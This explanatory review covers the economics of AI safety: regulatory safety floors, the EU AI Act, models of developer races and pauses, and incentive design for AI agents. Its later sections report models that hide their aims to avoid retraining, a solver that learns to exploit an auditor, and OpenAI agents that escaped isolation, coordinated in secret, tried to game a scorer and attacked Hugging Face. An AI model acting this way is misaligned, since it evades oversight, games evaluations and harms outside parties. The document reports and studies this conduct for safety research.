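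Minimum safety levels of 50 for the provider and 100 for the finished product double safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms could not have achieved this by promising each other to do more. Once the provider had contributed 50, the specialist could add 25 points instead of the promised 50 and earn 31.25 instead of 25. That would leave the provider with 12.5, so it would not trust the promise. The law makes the commitment binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. An enforceable contract could do the same if a court could measure safety well enough.

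They prove that, for any fixed split that gives both firms some revenue, at least one floor for the specialist just below the unregulated safety level will backfire. They also prove that slightly higher floors for both firms benefit both, if the product's floor rises twice as much as the provider's. In the example, both firms are better off than without regulation until the floors reach 75 for the provider and 150 for the product. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the provider's share of revenue is smaller. If that share were 20%, only floors between 45 and 50 would backfire.

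The firms may also agree on a new revenue split after the regulator announces the floor. If they choose the split that maximizes their total profit, a floor of 40 no longer backfires. They reduce the provider's share to just under 40%, where the provider still prefers to invest, and safety stays at 50. With floors from about 44 to 50, the firms earn more in total by accepting lower safety. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, a floor of 49 leads the firms to give the provider 88% of the revenue. Safety falls only from 50 to 49, but the specialist's profit falls to zero.

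Backfiring also appeared when the researchers let firms invest in performance as well as safety and computed the outcome for 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares. But in these models, safety is mainly something customers pay for. Without a rule, firms in the simple model wouldn't take a precaution that protected only outsiders and earned no revenue, so a floor could not reduce that precaution.

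### Competing firms and negotiated fees

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result about floors, using a model of one provider and several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong advice about cancelling a booking. The firms bear the cost of such accidents, which falls as they or the provider collect more safety training data. The provider collects its data first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own data and compete for customers.

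Suppose there are ten firms. A safety training example costs the provider $1 and a firm $20, but the firm's examples suit its own product better. To each firm, n examples from the provider are worth as much as √n of its own. Each firm wants the equivalent of 120 of its own examples, and the provider can charge higher fees to recover half of what it saves the firms. The provider then collects 2,500 examples, which are worth as much to each firm as 50 of its own, and each firm adds 70.

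The ten firms would gain if the provider collected 10,000 examples instead. The extra 7,500 would cost $7,500 and save each firm 50 examples, a total saving of $10,000. But the provider would recover only $5,000 of that in fees, so it doesn't collect them. This underinvestment wastes money without making the products less safe, because the firms collect more examples themselves to compensate. It would reduce final safety only if the provider's data alone took the firms past their own target.

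Competition has the opposite effect on the firms. A safer product lowers a firm's costs and wins customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch between firms. If the firms' products are moderately similar and accident costs halve when safety data double, the firms' target of 120 is twice the level that would maximise the industry's profit. But more competitors don't necessarily make products safer. With two firms instead of ten, the target rises to 180 under the same assumptions, because each firm sells more and so saves more by preventing accidents.

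In Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules never reduce safety unless they drive companies out of the market. In the example, a floor of 100 on final safety changes nothing because the firms already reach 120. A floor of 150 makes each firm collect 30 more examples, at a cost of $600. If the regulator instead requires the provider to collect 10,000 examples, each firm cuts its own collection from 70 to 20, and final safety stays at 120. The provider spends $7,500 more and recovers $5,000, so it will leave the market if it was earning less than $2,500. The regulator would have to require more than 14,400 examples from the provider to raise final safety.

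A subsidy avoids the risk of driving the provider out of the market. If the government paid half the cost of the provider's data, the provider would choose to collect 10,000 examples. Moving part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider would achieve less, because the provider would recover the cost by charging the firms higher fees.

### Why the models disagree about backfiring

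The two models differ mainly in who pays when the provider neglects safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider takes a share of revenue and bears none of the specialist's costs, so a minimum safety rule lets it make the specialist do more at the specialist's own expense. In Tsoy's model, a firm that expects to spend more on safety agrees to a lower fee, so the provider bears part of the cost of its own neglect.

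Changing the payment terms is enough to stop the safety floor from backfiring in the earlier two-firm example. Suppose that after the provider has invested, the specialist agrees to pay it a fixed fee equal to half of the revenue left after the specialist's safety costs. Without a floor, the provider contributes 25 points and earns 18.75. Because the fee is fixed, the specialist keeps all the revenue from each point it adds, so it adds 50, and final safety is 75. If the regulator set a floor of 70 and the provider invested nothing, the specialist would spend 49 to earn 70. The provider's fee would then be only 10.5, so it does better by continuing to invest.

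Firms in the two papers also respond differently to an unsafe model. Tsoy's firms make up for the provider's neglect even when no law requires it, so a legal minimum below their own target gives the provider no new opportunity to neglect safety. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same 25 points however unsafe the model is, unless a legal minimum forces it to add more.

Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to differences in how the two papers model safety costs, competition and bargaining. Bargaining seems to be the most important of these, since the two-firm calculation keeps the original costs and has no competing specialists. Laufer and colleagues include bargaining, but their firms settle the revenue shares before either invests. Their warning is therefore most relevant to a specialist that commits to a provider before knowing how safe the model will be. Tsoy's result fits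 a customer that can examine the model first and negotiate a discount for its faults.

Neither paper tests its model on market data. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce floors perfectly. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. In both papers' models, the downstream firm can only add safety, but a real firm could weaken the safeguards while adapting the provider's model. A floor for the provider alone would not prevent that.

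Even so, in both models, a floor for the finished product set just below current practice has no effect at best, and at worst lets the provider do less safety work. A regulator should therefore find out how safe existing products are before setting the floor. It makes sense to require the provider to do safety work that benefits many customers, and to set a separate floor for the finished product that covers the risks of its particular use. Both floors work only if a company can't pass the tests without making its product safer.

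### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act places duties on more than two kinds of company. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners that train a model further, integrators that build it into a product, and deployers, such as hospitals, that use the product. The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model is closer to a fine-tuner or integrator than to a deployer. The Act also calls an integrator a "provider", meaning the provider of an AI system rather than a model.

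The heaviest duties for products apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The heaviest duties for models apply to those with *systemic risk*, a category based partly on the amount of computing used in training.

| Company | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | August 2025 |
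| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus risk assessment, risk mitigation and incident reports | August 2025 |
| Integrator of a high-risk system | Risk management, accuracy, human oversight, formal assessment of compliance | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following instructions, human oversight, keeping logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |

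The duties for model providers come from the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and those for integrators and deployers come from Teichmann. The dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. According to the briefing, the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

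For now, the Act's safety duties fall mostly on providers of the most advanced models, which is not the arrangement that backfires. From December 2027, the duties will be most likely to backfire for high-risk products built on less advanced models. Integrators will have to manage the risks of these finished products, while the model providers will mainly have to supply documents. For products built on the most advanced models, both providers and integrators will have safety duties, as Laufer and colleagues recommend. However, most of the Act's duties require companies to follow a process, not to reach a measured level of safety, so it is hard to tell whether they demand more than companies already do.

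The rules may not cover some companies that fine-tune models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model does not automatically take on all the duties of a model provider, and Teichmann describes the threshold for taking on those duties as a grey area. A company that weakened a model's safeguards might therefore escape them, and it would also escape the duties for high-risk systems if its product were not high-risk.

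The Act also requires companies to share information. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties for that system. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. This help would make the new provider's safety work cheaper. If the new provider could get the information before signing a contract, it could also negotiate a lower price for an unsafe system, as in Tsoy's model. But the original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

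## Rules for developers racing one another

The rules in the EU AI Act apply to each company whatever its competitors do, but competition creates a further problem. The first developer to release a much more powerful model may collect most of the profit, but everyone shares the risk if haste makes the model dangerous. Haste is therefore an externality, like pollution, except that the people it harms include competitors, who may respond by hurrying too.

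Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. If the winner's safety is 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of working safely and otherwise causes a disaster.

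Suppose team A's capability is 0.3 higher than team B's, both know it, and neither values the other's success. If A chose a safety level above 0.3, B could win with a safety level above zero. A therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If each team valued the other's success half as much as its own, A could raise its safety to 0.6, which would lower the chance of disaster to 40%. B could still overtake A by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would gain no more from a 30% chance of its own success than from A's 60% chance.

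More teams can increase the danger, partly because they tend to narrow the winner's lead. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can become less safe when they know more about one another's capabilities. But each team in their model chooses only once, so none can slow down and see whether the others follow.

### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first to deploy gets the prize, but a catastrophe would hurt both.

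Suppose deployment costs 9 and is safe 90% of the time, and a catastrophe would cause each developer a loss of 90. If the prize is worth 15, the developer that deploys first expects 13.5 from the prize, minus 9 for deployment and 9 for the risk of catastrophe, a total of −4.5. The other developer gets no prize but still bears the risk, so it expects −9. Each would rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

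With these numbers, going first is better than going second when the prize is worth more than 10, but it is profitable on average only above 20. Tan calls the range in between the *suicide region*. Doubling the harm to 180 raises the upper limit to 30 and leaves the lower one at 10, because the expected harm is the same for both developers and cancels out when either compares going first with going second. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe would not deter the race, and that smaller disasters would not be effective warnings.

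The harm cancels out only if B will deploy anyway. If A's waiting would persuade B to wait too, A would be choosing between −4.5 and zero. Tan discusses an earlier model in which mutual restraint is stable when the risk is large enough, and attributes the difference to the fact that players in the earlier model choose before the race begins.

However, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that restraint is possible even after a race has started. In their model, each of two firms can stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits, but also the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Suppose that further development would raise a firm's profits by 5% a year if its rival stood still. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk of disaster reaches 5% a year, because a firm that stops there knows its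 rival will notice and stop too. With a winner-takes-all prize, the gain from continuing would be much larger, and the firms could stop far later.

### Races with human players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as companies. Each round, they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

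Anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the two higher levels, and found no significant difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

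The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was significant in only one of the two full analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates suggest that players who were behind chose Unsafe less often. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

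The rules of the game still show when safety can sustain itself. Suppose both players pick one approach for the whole race. A player can then expect these points:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

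It is an equilibrium for both players to be Safe only if the maximum risk is at least 51.5%, because below that a player gains by being Unsafe against a Safe rival. It remains an equilibrium for both to be Unsafe up to a maximum risk of 92.1%. When the maximum risk is between 13.2% and 51.5%, both players would do better if both were Safe, but neither has reason to stay Safe, so a designer has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty.

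When the maximum risk is between 51.5% and 92.1%, the existing payoffs make Safe the better choice for a player who is confident enough that the rival will also choose it. At a maximum risk of 60%, the player must think the rival is at least 68% likely to choose Safe, while at 90%, a 3% chance is enough. People chose Unsafe equally often at both levels, so they don't seem to have reasoned this way.

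Mutual safety is more fragile if players can change their approach during the race. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, the chance of a setback would be only 6.7%. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always playing Safe is never an equilibrium in their experiment once conditional strategies are available. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium among their four strategies is to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Copying removes the rival's half-step lead in the next round, provided the player can see what the rival did.

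The experiment models rivalry more than shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A developer that expected others to bear most of the harm would have less reason to be careful than these players had.

### Races between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared 60 records of play from each with the human data. This is how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds:

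| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models played much more uniformly than people did. GPT-5-nano played cautiously in almost every race, while the human players between them showed all 11 common patterns the researchers identified. A model whose average is close to the human average may still respond quite differently to its rival.

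In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When its instructions described it as an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most fully on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. Giving it the arithmetic for the current round raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. These results are therefore poor evidence of how an AI system would behave if it understood what was at stake. Several of the models are also small or have newer successors.

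### Pausing until safety catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can slow, pause and resume development. A *safety threshold*, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can increase their capabilities. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster.

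Under the pacing rule, a firm that is behind develops at full speed. The leader may go a certain distance above the safety threshold, but then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they pause together until the threshold reaches them, and then advance only as fast as it rises. If both are already too far above the threshold, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting.

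Suppose development at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%, while safety advances at half that speed. Two firms that race gain an extra 5% a year in profits compared with two that pace. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up 15%. If the risk is constant above the threshold, these figures mark the boundaries between three outcomes:

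| Yearly risk above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 15% | Pacing |

The middle range has the same problem of expectations as the experiment. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would be 2% and 6%.

The most profitable way to break the rule is to race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new model only when the firm deploys it. In the example, each year of undetected racing gives a firm a lead worth half a year of full-speed development, and the firm keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. The only deterrent is that the rival will respond by racing permanently.

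The lower the risk, the sooner the rival must find out. If firms discount future profits at 15% a year, the paper's formulas give a limit of about six months when the yearly risk is 5.5%, one year when it is 6%, and nearly six years when it is 10%. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay in detection. A secret race could still cause harm before any rival detected it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas in the paper's model a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it.

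*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, also considers firms that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay and suspect that the rival may never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection makes stopping possible again.

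The rule also depends on someone measuring whether safety has reached the threshold. A developer that wanted to continue could openly claim that the threshold had been met. To prevent this, the developers would have to agree beforehand on which tests define the threshold and who judges the results.

### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that needs no government. A matchmaker introduces developers who could gain by sharing data, computing power or research. It charges them for each deal and spends the money on safety research. The fee is *Pigouvian*, meaning it equals the harm the deal does to others, in this case by speeding up the race.

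Suppose two developers would together gain $10bn from a deal that brings deployment forward and so raises the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $100bn, the deal adds $3bn of expected harm, so the fee should be $3bn. The developers will agree to pay it if finding and checking a partner on their own would cost them more.

Once the matchmaker has introduced the developers, their most profitable deviation is to make their next deal directly, which saves each of them the $1.5bn fee. The matchmaker can respond by excluding them from later deals, each of which is worth $3.5bn to a developer after the fee. This threat is strong if developers expect many more deals. But if a developer expects at most one more deal, and the chance of that deal is below about 43%, it does better by avoiding the fee. The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest near the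 end of the race, when haste may be most dangerous.

The correct fee may also be more than developers will pay. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the fee would be $30bn, and the developers would refuse the deal. Refusal is the right outcome for that deal, but it leaves the matchmaker with nothing to spend on safety. If the matchmaker lowered the fee to attract customers, it would be helping developers race at the public's expense.

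Kapelko warns that some safety research also makes AI more capable. If too much of the fee money goes to such work, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety. The matchmaker therefore has to judge what research will do before funding it, while the developers paying the fees have reason to favour projects that help their products. Kapelko proves that the scheme can eventually eliminate Tan's suicide region, but only if this leakage into capabilities is small enough and developers keep making deals.

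### Sharing the prize

Under a *windfall clause*, a developer promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits. If some of the money goes to the losing developer, coming second is less bad, so each developer has less reason to hurry.

The suicide region in the earlier example disappears if the winner gives the loser a third of the prize. Going first is then better than going second only if the prize is worth more than 30, and above that value going first is also profitable on average. At 30, the prize covers the cost of deployment and the expected harm to both developers, but not any harm to outsiders. If a catastrophe did ten times as much harm, the loser's share would have to be about 48%. An equal split would give the loser too much, because neither developer would then want to pay the cost of going first.

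A developer also has to be willing to sign. Two developers with equal chances of winning can each expect half the prize with or without the clause. If one had an 80% chance, its expected share would fall from 80% to 60% with the clause. It might still sign if it thought the clause would prevent a disaster, but an agreement is easier to reach before anyone has a clear lead.

The most profitable deviation is to win and refuse to pay, which would save the winner 10 if the prize is 30. A court can enforce the promise if the prize is ordinary profit. But Tan assumes that the first developer of AGI will gain decisive military and economic power, and nobody could easily make such a winner pay. If the loser expects the winner to break the promise, the suicide region returns. The clause is therefore more useful for commercial races than for the contest that Tan fears most.

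It can nevertheless support other agreements. Tan expects verification to slow development, but also expects that a developer close to AGI would be tempted to break away, and suggests prize-sharing to reduce that temptation. Tan's other remedy, making a developer liable for the harm, would work only if the developer could pay.

| Design | What someone must observe | Most profitable deviation | What deters it |
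|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing rule | Internal capabilities and the state of safety | Racing in secret | The rival resumes racing |
| Matchmaker | Deals and the effects of the research it funds | Dealing directly | Exclusion from later deals |
| Windfall clause | The winner's profits | Keeping the whole prize | Courts, if the winner is still subject to them |

### More developers and different beliefs

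An agreement is harder to sustain with more developers, even if each is fairly trustworthy. Suppose a developer would slow down only if it were 68% sure that all its rivals would too, as in the experiment with a maximum risk of 60%. It would slow down if it had one rival that was 90% likely to comply, but it would race against four such rivals, because the chance that all four comply is only 66% if each decides independently.

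When every firm can immediately see when another stops, the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. The last active firm would choose to stop, the one before it knows this and so stops too, and so on back to the first. The later results on delay and trust, and the pacing rule, cover only two firms. None of this helps with a developer that does not sign an agreement.

The models also assume that the firms agree about the danger. Suppose that in the pacing example one firm puts the yearly risk at 3% and the other at 12%. The optimist will race no matter what its rival does. The pessimist would pace if its rival shared its estimate, but because the optimist always races, the pessimist does better to race too. If the pessimist were in the lead and put the risk at 20%, it would gain by slowing down for a while, but the optimist would soon catch up. The firm that sees the least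 risk can therefore determine how fast both firms go, so shared evidence about the risk may do as much good as monitoring.

### Competition law

Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic has suggested. Antitrust law generally restricts agreements in which rivals limit their output, because these usually raise prices and protect the companies involved. A pause could have the same effects, even if its purpose were safety.

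The three designs differ in how exposed they are to antitrust law. Under the pacing rule, each firm could in principle respond on its own to what it sees its rival do, and US law doesn't usually treat parallel conduct alone as an illegal agreement. But firms choosing between racing and pacing need to know what the others intend, and discussing it could make them look like a cartel. A matchmaker would arrange cooperation between competitors directly, and a windfall clause would give each of them a stake in its rival's success.

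A national law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid most of this difficulty. Developers in that country would also no longer need to trust one another. Legislators would still have to make sure that the law didn't simply protect the leading companies.

### What developers did in 2026

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*. If both men meant what they said, a lack of trust and verification was then a bigger obstacle to a pause than different aims.

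By September, Amodei (2026) was calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A general slowdown could preserve a leader's advantage, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's rule would not, because the leader has to wait while its rival catches up. One test of any proposal from a leading developer is therefore whether it would let others close the gap.

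Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), separates principles for legislation from steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, which cover risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing itself, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. OpenAI has also said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and support mandatory national rules.

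OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to the technology site tbreak, the reasons were the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

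OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and monitoring. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the system raised an alarm, staff had to pause the training run or test unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Many jobs stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

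The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access.

Neither pause appears to have been conditional on what rivals did. OpenAI stopped because of problems with its own models, without waiting for Anthropic to stop, and the reported conditions for resuming in August concerned its own security. Anthropic didn't follow. It replied in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

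The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay without a promise from its competitors. But each lasted two weeks or less, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for months, while a rival moved ahead, to reduce a risk borne mostly by others.

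## AI agents as the strategic actors

AI agents are AI models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own. Such agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face that led to OpenAI's August pause, and nobody at OpenAI ordered it. Fines and lawsuits put pressure on the company that runs the agents, but a designer could also set rules for the agents themselves. Those rules can work only if agents respond to incentives, which can mean two different things.

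### Training and reasoning

A developer can train a model by letting it attempt tasks many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20% of its attempts and those attempts score well, it will take the shortcut more often after training, even if it has no information about the scoring. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" only to describe behaviour that training makes more likely.

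A model can also reason about consequences while it works. If its instructions say that cheating leads to disqualification, it may conclude that cheating isn't worthwhile and change its behavior without further training. As with people, deterrence works only if the model believes the threat and is pursuing something that the penalty would take away.

How a designer should punish an AI agent depends on whether the punishment works through training or through the agent's reasoning. A penalty in training can work without any announcement, but the developer has to apply it repeatedly, and it changes later versions of the model, not the copy that misbehaved. A threat that works through reasoning has to be public and credible, but nobody has to carry it out if it succeeds.

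Mechanism designers usually take people's aims as given. A developer can try to change a model's aims, but training doesn't reliably produce the aim that the developer rewards, so incentives may still be needed. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the right and ignored it.

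A model that foresees training also has a reason to hide its present aims from its developer. If revealing them would lead the developer to train them away, the model does better to behave as the developer wants until training ends. This is a form of the ratchet effect, because the model holds back behaviour to avoid a change in its goals. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which models complied during tests but pursued other aims elsewhere, and one in which larger models were more opposed to changes in their values.

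### A solver and an auditor

Agarwal and colleagues at Princeton adapt the inspection game to train two models together. The *solver* answers a question or declines to, and the *auditor* decides whether to challenge the answer. The researchers train the auditor as well because the solver could learn to exploit the weak points of an auditor that never changed.

The solver earns r_A for a good answer and r_M, a smaller or negative amount, for a bad answer that the auditor catches. An answer that nobody audits also earns r_A. A bad answer brings the solver an extra gain, Ω, perhaps because earlier training favoured a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. The auditor earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for every audit, and loses r_fp for challenging a good answer. The equilibrium is the inspection game's, restated in these terms:

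- share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) ÷ (r_catch + r_fp)
- share of answers audited = Ω ÷ (r_A − r_M)

Suppose a catch adds 10 to the auditor's payoff, an audit subtracts 1 and a false alarm subtracts a further 2. The solver then gives good answers 9/12 of the time, or 75%. If Ω is 1, r_A is 1 and r_M is −4, the auditor checks 20% of answers. As with human inspectors, a harsher penalty for the solver reduces how often the auditor checks but doesn't change how often the solver gives bad answers.

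In theory, the designer can set rewards that bring good answers as close to 100%, and audits as close to zero, as it likes. Raising the reward for a catch to 100 would bring good answers to 97%, and widening the gap between r_A and r_M to 100 would cut audits to 1%. But the models may be unable to learn exactly that behaviour, and training doesn't settle into the equilibrium.

In the original example, suppose the solver improves slightly and gives good answers 80% of the time. Each audit now loses the auditor 0.6 on average, so training makes it audit less. Once the auditor checks only 10% of answers, the solver gains 0.5 more from a bad answer than from a good one, so training makes it give more bad answers. When good answers fall to 70%, each audit gains the auditor 0.6 on average, and it starts checking more again. The two models can cycle like this indefinitely.

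The designer wants good answers without spending resources on audits, but no fixed rewards make that outcome stable as long as Ω is above zero. Fixed rewards can produce a stable outcome in which the solver behaves well and the auditor checks everything, but only if the designer rewards the auditor for pointless checks.

### Changing the rewards during training

Models change gradually, so a designer can try to alter the rewards before good behaviour unravels. Agarwal and colleagues start by putting a value on each outcome:

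| Outcome | Value to the designer |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, no challenge | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
| Solver declines to answer | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

With these values, if the auditor catches nothing, the solver should answer only when it has more than a 55% chance of being right. If the auditor catches half of all wrong answers and raises no false alarms, that threshold falls to 28%. The right threshold therefore depends on how accurate the auditor is, which is a reason to train the two together.

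The two models never receive these values directly as rewards. A separate program, the controller, chooses among eight sets of rewards. In each round, the researchers train the solver and then the auditor under the chosen set, and measure the results on separate problems. The controller keeps a running average of the value each set has produced, with recent rounds counting most. It adds a random amount to each average, then picks the set with the highest result. The random amount varies more for sets it has rarely tried, so the controller keeps testing them. This method, *Thompson sampling*, doesn't require the designer to know Ω or solve any equations.

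Agarwal and colleagues tested the scheme on a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write a test that it expected the program to fail. The researchers counted every incorrect program that the solver submitted as a *hallucination*. After 80 rounds, these were the shares of all attempts on the validation problems:

| Training method | Hallucinations |
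|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default set | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards for right and wrong answers | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The adaptive method's rate is 52% lower than that of the best alternative. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, its rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the model trained on fixed rewards for right and wrong answers.

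A model can avoid every hallucination by never answering, and part of the improvement came from declining more often. The programs the model did submit were also more likely to be correct, so it had learned something about when to answer. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer tasks than the model with fixed rewards, and by the designer's own values it did worse than the untrained model. The balance it had learned between answering and declining on one set of problems didn't suit another set.

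At the end of the adaptive run, the controller rated the default rewards among the best of the eight sets, even though using them throughout had achieved almost nothing. This fits the theory that changing the rewards matters more than finding one good set. But the researchers trained each variant only once, so luck may explain some of the gap. They also used one small model on a task where a computer can check every answer. Many tasks that worry safety researchers have no such check, and a more capable solver might try to influence the check.

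### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to influence a check while the company was running them on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, many of which were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the main participant was a research model used only internally, and the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

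Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without doing the task. They believed the automated scorer would also check how they got the answer and disqualify them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have received full marks by just submitting their answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make their answers appear legitimate, and that search led to the attack.

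The investigators used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it. Many also had other reasons: 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 were trying to help their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it.

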